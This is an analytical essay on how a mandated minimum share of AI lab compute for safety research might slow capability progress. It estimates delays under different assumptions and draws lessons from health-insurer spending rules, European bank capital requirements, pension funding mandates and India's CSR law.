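Gan's delay estimate takes the original arrival dates as given, so what made each level easier or harder to reach doesn't affect it. The estimate does depend on how much slower Anthropic would have been with fewer chips, which can't be inferred from METR's overall growth rates. METR saw no major shortage of compute, data or ideas that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident about this, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study. Even if METR is right and the planned compute is sufficient, a 40 percent cut could still slow progress considerably.

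In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that outsiders can't check METR's reasoning about bottlenecks because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that details of what drives the acceleration could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

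As AI does more of the work, cutting compute may slow research by more than the square root implies, because the lab loses research labour as well as experiments. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI labour for every workday of human labour. Its median researcher, ranked by use of AI agents, used more than $600 of AI output a day at customer prices. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit on progress as other bottlenecks ease. Its researchers also ran more experiments per person in 2026, but they had better AI and more compute, so the increase doesn't show which mattered more.

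Whitfill and Wu's estimates of how well researchers can replace chips conflict, and would imply quite different responses to a cut. The next table therefore varies the exponent in Gan's equation, where 0.5 is the square root, and keeps the original period at 18 months.

| Exponent | Initial fall in research speed if research gives up all 20 units | Delay if research gives up half | Delay if research gives up all |
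|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 14% | 0.9 months | 2.1 months |
| 0.5 | 23% | 1.3 months | 3.0 months |
| 1 | 40% | 1.7 months | 4.0 months |

The delay stays below 4.4 months however high the exponent, because capability compute takes that long to grow from 30 units back to 50 if it doubles every six months. If customers give up the compute instead, the delay in Gan's model is zero whichever row is right, so who gives it up matters at least as much as the exponent.

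The delay also depends on how long the period would have lasted without the floor. If AI assistance shortened it from 18 months to 9, a lab that took all the compute for the floor from capability research would finish 1.9 months late under the square-root rule.

The growth rate of compute affects the delay more. If compute doubled every 12 months instead of every 6, the delay for an 18-month period would be 3.9 months. If a chip shortage stopped growth, the delay would be 5.2 months under the square-root rule and 12 months if research speed were proportional to compute.

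## What spending requirements did in other industries

No government has imposed a safety floor on an AI lab, so predictions about labs rest on models and on what labs did for other reasons. But governments have required insurers, banks and other companies to meet a ratio or make a payment, and economists have studied whether those companies raised more money or cut something else.

### Paying for a minimum share out of profit

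A US rule for health insurers has almost the same form as a safety floor. Since 2011, insurers have had to spend on medical care at least 80 percent of the premiums they collect from individuals and small employers, and at least 85 percent of those from large employers. An insurer that collects $100 from individuals and spends $79 on care must refund $1.

An insurer below the minimum can comply by spending more on care or, as lawmakers wanted, by lowering premiums. *Regulating Markups in U.S. Health Insurance* (Cicala, Lieber and Marone, 2018) used insurers' accounts from 2005 to 2013 to see which happened. It compared insurers whose average share in 2006–2010 was below the minimum with insurers that already met it or were exempt as nonprofits. The table gives the results for policies sold to individuals, where the rule had the most effect. The 95 percent ranges are calculated from the paper's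 standard errors.

| Change relative to the comparison group | Average after 2010 | 95% range | In 2011 | In 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of premiums spent on care | +7.3 points | +3.8 to +10.8 | +6.6 | +9.4 |
| Spending on care per customer | +6.8% | +1 to +13 | +4.8 | +11.2 |
| Premium per customer | −2.5% | −7 to +2 | −3.6 | −0.8 |

These insurers had been about 8 points short on average, so they closed most of the gap. Higher spending on care accounted for 57 percent of the adjustment in 2011 and 93 percent by 2013, with lower premiums accounting for the rest. A second set of estimates, which allows for how far below the minimum each insurer started, gives 48 and 84 percent. In this second set, premiums fell by a small but statistically significant amount, so Cicala and colleagues' conclusion that the rule left premiums unchanged is slightly too strong. For employer policies,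 spending on care rose by about 2 percent, but this estimate is imprecise.

Before the rule took effect, the insurers below the minimum collected about $2,329 a year per individual customer and spent $1,645 on care, which left $684 for administration and profit. Spending 6.8 percent more on care costs $112 per customer. Administrative spending fell by roughly 14 percent, or about $40 per customer, though the data on it start only in 2010 and the true change could be close to zero. Insurers collected about as much from their customers as before, so most of the $112 probably came out of profit.

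Other changes to health insurance at the time might explain some of this. If the affected insurers had gained sicker customers, their spending would have risen even without the rule. Cicala and colleagues calculate that even if enrolment had grown by 20 percent, the new customers would have had to cost 42 percent more than the old ones to explain the result. They consider that unlikely.

The agency that runs the programme had measured its success in a way that could not detect this response. It calculated how high premiums would have been if insurers' current spending on care had made up the old share of premiums. Suppose an insurer spends $80 of every $100 in premiums on care, up from $71. At the old ratio, $80 of care would go with a premium of $113, so the agency would credit the rule with saving customers $13. But if the premium was $100 all along and the insurer spent $9 more on care,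 customers saved nothing. Assuming that AI labs have fixed budgets carries a similar risk, because it means attributing the whole change in a ratio to one of its two numbers.

Cicala and colleagues' explanation for the higher spending also applies to safety floors. Insurers normally try to hold down medical costs, for example by bargaining with hospitals. An insurer that cuts its costs from $80 to $79 has to pay for that effort, but its customers receive the dollar it saved. Similarly, suppose careful planning would let a lab's safety team get the results of 25 units of compute from 15. Without a floor, the lab could use the other 10 units for something else. With a 25 percent floor, it would have to use them on safety anyway, so it would have less reason to plan carefully. The floor could then raise safety compute much more than it raised safety research.

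Like labs, insurers choose both the required spending and the total it is measured against. But extra spending on care does not raise an insurer's premium income, whereas extra safety chips add to a lab's total compute. An insurer that spends $71 of every $100 on care needs to spend another $9 to reach 80 percent. If each added dollar also counted toward the total, as it would for a lab, the insurer would need to spend another $45. These insurers also had a comfortable margin, which OpenAI, for example, does not. And customers buy insurance so that the insurer will pay for care, while few of a lab's customers pay it to do safety research.

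Changes in accounting probably explain little of the result. Cicala and colleagues found that the adjustments the rule allows raised the ratio by only about 2 percentage points more at insurers that would have owed refunds than at others. But according to a later analysis, reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Experts say vertically integrated insurers, providers may be able to skirt medical*, insurers that own clinics may be able to game the ratio. Such an insurer could pay its own clinic a high price, count the payment as care and keep the money in the group. Under a safety floor measured in dollars, a company that owns both an AI lab and the data centres the lab uses could similarly overcharge its safety team for chips.

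### Meeting a ratio by shrinking

European banks responded quite differently to a higher required ratio. In October 2011 the European Banking Authority told 61 banks to raise their core capital to 9 percent of their risk-weighted assets by the end of June 2012. The previous minimum was 5 percent. Core capital is mainly money from shareholders and profits the bank has kept, which can absorb losses. Risk-weighted assets are the bank's loans and investments, with riskier ones counted more heavily.

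A bank with €7.1 billion of core capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets can reach a 9 percent capital ratio by raising another €1.9 billion from shareholders, or by keeping the same capital and cutting its risk-weighted assets to €78.9 billion. Regulators generally prefer the first option because it makes the bank safer without reducing lending.

*Banks Response to Higher Capital Requirements* (Gropp, Mosk and colleagues, 2019) compared the covered banks with similar European banks that the exercise left out. The authority had picked the largest banks in each country until they made up half of that country's banking sector, so a bank of the same size could be covered in one country and left out in another. *Bank Response to Higher Capital Requirements* (Mosk, 2018), which summarises the results, reports that the covered banks raised their capital ratios by 1.9 percentage points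 more than the others. Both groups increased their capital by 19 percent. The difference arose because the covered banks reduced their risk-weighted assets, mostly by lending less to businesses and households.

Without the comparison group, the 19 percent rise would have looked like a success for the rule. Similarly, if a lab's total compute doubled after a floor took effect, an observer could credit the floor for growth that would have happened anyway.

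The cuts also affected the banks' customers. The covered banks reduced their supply of syndicated loans, which several banks make together, by 17 percentage points relative to other banks. Businesses that had relied heavily on covered banks then had investment growth 6 percentage points lower and sales growth 5 points lower than businesses that had relied on them less. The effect came from companies not listed on a stock exchange, which had fewer other ways to raise money. If labs took compute for safety from customers, those who could not easily switch to another supplier would probably suffer most.

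Gropp and colleagues argue that debt overhang kept banks from raising new capital. When a heavily indebted bank sells new shares, its shareholders bear the expense, but much of the benefit goes to its existing lenders, who become more likely to get their money back. Banks with more subordinated debt, which is repaid only after other debts, were more likely to shrink, as this explanation predicts. A lab's shareholders may be similarly reluctant to fund safety research, since much of its benefit goes to the public.

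A later paper by most of the same researchers changes the picture. Gropp, Mosk and colleagues (2024), in *Supranational Rules, National Discretion*, looked at the deductions that banks must make when they calculate their regulatory capital. These include goodwill, the amount a bank has paid for another business above the value of its net assets, which is of little use in a crisis. By deducting less, a bank can report more capital without raising any. From 2010 to 2012, the average covered bank's ratio rose by 2.02 percentage points, made up as follows:

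- smaller deductions, 0.80 points
- lower risk-weighted assets, 0.61 points
- more shareholders' equity, 0.60 points

These figures describe only the covered banks. Compared with other banks, the covered banks reduced their deductions by 11 percent of their 2010 equity. Without that reduction, their capital position would not have improved materially relative to other banks. Much of the apparent improvement came from how banks calculated their capital, so the earlier paper's conclusion that banks shrank instead of raising equity is incomplete.

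National supervisors had to approve each bank's plan, and some helped, for example by turning tax assets that would normally be deducted into government-guaranteed tax credits. Banks used such methods more in countries where supervisors had more discretion and where lending was likely to tighten. The cost of insuring against default changed no differently for covered banks than for other banks, which suggests that investors did not think the higher ratios had made the covered banks safer. A government that wanted its AI companies to stay ahead would also be tempted to accept generous accounting for a safety floor.

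Banks under a capital rule resemble labs in the first year of a safety floor, because both must comply before they can easily add to their resources. But capital funds loans, so a bank can comply by replacing debt with equity, without cutting any loans. A lab with a fixed number of chips has to take compute for safety research from other work. The covered banks cut lending even though the rule did not force them to, so one might expect labs to cut capability research at least as readily.

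Shrinking is much less attractive for a lab than for a bank. To reach 25 percent without adding any safety research, the lab in the running example would have to cut its total from 100 units to 24 and its capability research from 94 units to 18. No lab would choose that if it could instead move 19 units from capability to safety research and keep 75 units of capability research. Banks can also let loans run off and stop paying to fund them, while a lab has already promised to pay for most of its chips.

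Mosk blames the fall in lending partly on the short notice and partly on the target being a ratio. In 2009, US regulators instead told banks how many dollars of new capital to raise, so a bank could not comply by lending less. If a safety floor were a fixed amount of research, a lab likewise could not comply by cutting capability spending, though the floor would become trivial as the lab grew.

### A required payment when money is short

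Some requirements take money from a company no matter what else the company does. US companies that promise workers a fixed pension must set money aside for it, and must contribute more when the pension fund falls too far short. These payments don't make the company's projects less profitable, so a fall in investment afterwards would suggest that the company was short of money.

Companies with weak pension funds may also have poor prospects, and would then invest less anyway. Rauh (2006), in *Investment and Financing Constraints*, addressed this problem using abrupt steps in the funding rules, which can require quite different payments from companies whose pension funds are in nearly the same condition. He could therefore compare companies with different required payments while allowing for the condition of their funds. He found that companies invested less in buildings and equipment when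 they had to contribute more. The effect was clearest at companies that had trouble raising money, as judged by measures such as credit ratings. Companies also invested less when they owed more solely because of unexpected movements in financial markets, which managers could not have planned.

Bakke and Whited (2012) made the main challenge in *Threshold Events and Identification*, tracing Rauh's result to companies with severely underfunded pensions. These companies make up a small part of the sample and differ sharply from the rest. Rauh's finding is therefore a poor guide to how an ordinary company responds, though the effect may still be real for the severely underfunded ones.

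Companies may also cut things other than buildings and equipment. According to a University of Oklahoma summary of work by Bakke and a colleague, companies that suddenly lost cash to pension payments cut research and development, dismissed workers and reduced the credit they gave to customers. That list does not include capital expenditure, which Rauh measured. For AI labs, the cut in research is the more worrying result because most of their compute goes to research.

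Whited's *What Can Cash Shortfalls and Windfalls Tell Us About Finance Constraints?* models how companies respond to cash shortfalls. In the model, companies cut real activity when outside finance is expensive and raise money instead when it is cheap. They also try hard to avoid shortfalls, so they suffer them only after a serious loss of profit. The companies that researchers see making painful pension payments are therefore often already in trouble. Whited adds that common statistical tests can indicate a shortage of money where none exists.

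A company with a large pension deficit can still have enough cash to make a required payment and keep investing. *How does the Funding Status of Defined Benefit Pension Plans Affect Investment* gives the example of Caterpillar, the machinery maker. Between 2010 and 2011, its pension deficit grew by $2.5 billion while its total investment rose by $8.38 billion, and it still had $3.1 billion in cash.

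Companies that pay dividends can also cut them to help cover required spending. *Pension funding constraints and corporate expenditures*, a study of large British companies, found that those that put more into their pension funds paid noticeably less to shareholders. After a 2004 law tightened the funding rules, both dividends and investment became more sensitive to pension contributions. Google and Meta could cut payments to shareholders to help pay for a safety floor, but a start-up that pays no dividends could not.

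The pension studies are most relevant to developers that are already short of money, such as the start-up with 18 months of cash in the earlier example. They are much less relevant to Anthropic, which after its stock market listing had far more cash than a 25 percent floor would cost in a year.

A company also owes the same pension payment whether it builds one factory or two. The pension rule is therefore more like a requirement to do a fixed amount of safety research than a requirement to devote a set share to safety. A required share could reduce capability research even at a lab with unlimited cash.

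### Companies already above the minimum

A floor may also influence companies that already exceed it. India's Companies Act of 2013 requires companies above certain size or profit thresholds to spend at least 2 percent of their net profit on corporate social responsibility, such as supporting schools and health programmes. The rule is "comply-or-explain", so a company may spend less if it gives its reasons.

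Dharmapala and Khanna (2016), in *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility*, compared companies just above the thresholds with companies just below them, which are otherwise likely to be similar. They also collected detailed spending figures for a group of large companies. Those that had been spending less than 2 percent increased their spending after the rule took effect, but those above 2 percent reduced it.

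India's experience suggests that labs above a safety floor might cut their safety spending, although the simple model assumes they would leave it unchanged. Suppose three labs have 100 units of research compute each and devote 2, 6 and 12 units to safety, and the government introduces a 5 percent floor. If only the first lab reacts, total safety research rises from 20 units to 23. If the other two treat 5 percent as the normal amount and cut back to it, the total falls to 15.

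A company that spends generously partly to distinguish itself may cut back because standing out is harder once every company has to spend something. Managers who want to cut the budget can also point to the official figure as enough. Chance may play a part too, since companies that spend unusually much in one year often spend less in the next, with or without a law. Cicala and colleagues guarded against this by classifying insurers on a five-year average. The results for large Indian companies are therefore weaker evidence than a comparison of similar companies on either side of a threshold would be.

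The risk matters most for plans that start with a low floor, such as the AI Futures Project's 5 percent. If that floor applied to research compute, Anthropic would only just exceed it. The AI Futures Project would also make labs publish the safety research they count toward the floor, so a lab might report only the minimum while doing more. A regulator would then see the official share fall and might wrongly conclude that the lab had cut its safety work.

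A regulator could forbid labs that already exceed the floor from reducing the share they spend on safety. But this would put the strictest requirement on the labs that had done the most voluntarily, and it would give any lab that expected the rule a reason to keep its safety share low until the rule took effect.

Manchiraju and Rajgopal (2017), in *Does Corporate Social Responsibility (CSR) Create Shareholder Value?*, estimated from share price movements that the Indian law lowered the share prices of affected companies by an average of 4.1 percent. If a company's shares are worth its future profits, giving away 2 percent of those profits for nothing in return should lower the price by about 2 percent, or by less if the company already spent money on social causes. Investors may have expected further costs, such as more government interference, or the estimate may be too high. Investors might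 likewise mark down a lab's shares by more than a safety floor costs if they saw the floor as a sign of stricter rules to come.

*Who Benefits from Mandatory CSR?* also finds that the rule reduced company value on average, even after allowing for what companies had spent voluntarily. But profitable companies benefited, as did makers of everyday consumer goods that had already done CSR work, while industrial companies and those with high capital expenditure did worse. Frontier labs spend heavily on infrastructure, so they look more like the companies that did worse. Consumer brands can also use CSR to attract shoppers, though a lab may gain something similar if business customers prefer a supplier they consider safe.

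India's rule is less useful for predicting total compute. Two percent of profit is a small part of what most companies spend, so they can comply without changing their plans. A similar rule for AI would also exempt some of the largest labs, because a company that makes no profit, such as OpenAI, would owe nothing.

### Which conditions led to which response

Companies often began with what they could change fastest. Insurers lowered premiums in the first year, then mostly raised spending. Banks, which had eight months, reduced lending and deductions. Labs would probably start by moving chips they already have, so a study of only the first year could overstate the permanent cut in other work.

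None of the four rules required as big a change as a 25 percent safety floor might. The affected insurers spent about 71 percent of individual premiums on care before the rule and had to raise that share by about an eighth to reach 80 percent. The required capital ratio for European banks rose from 5 to 9 percent, but many banks were already above 5. A lab that raised its safety share from 6 to 25 percent would more than quadruple it. Companies that meet a modest requirement out of profit may not be able to meet one that large.

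The studies of insurers and banks also measure how covered companies changed relative to others, so they can't show what happened to the whole industry if the rule affected both groups. A floor on every frontier lab would leave no comparison group and could raise chip prices for everyone, so its effect on total compute would be harder to measure than the effects of these rules.

| Condition | What companies did | Strength of the evidence | AI developers in a similar position |
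|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy profit margin and several years to adjust | Insurers spent more on the required item and kept less profit; premiums changed little | Good for individual policies, weak for employer policies | Labs with ample money, once more chips can arrive |
| Ratio as the target, short notice, reluctance to raise capital | Banks reduced lending and other assets | Good, but later work shows that accounting changes also mattered a lot | Any lab in the first year of a floor |
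| Lenient supervisors and discretion over what counts | Banks reported more capital without a matching increase in equity | Good | Labs under a loose definition of safety research |
| Required payment when outside money is expensive | Companies cut investment, research or jobs | Disputed; the investment result comes from a few companies with severely underfunded pensions | Start-ups, and large labs if investors withdraw |
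| Required payment by companies that pay dividends | British companies paid shareholders less | Moderate; the link may not be wholly causal | Google and Meta |
| Voluntary spending already above the minimum | Large Indian companies cut back | Suggestive | Labs that exceed a low initial floor |
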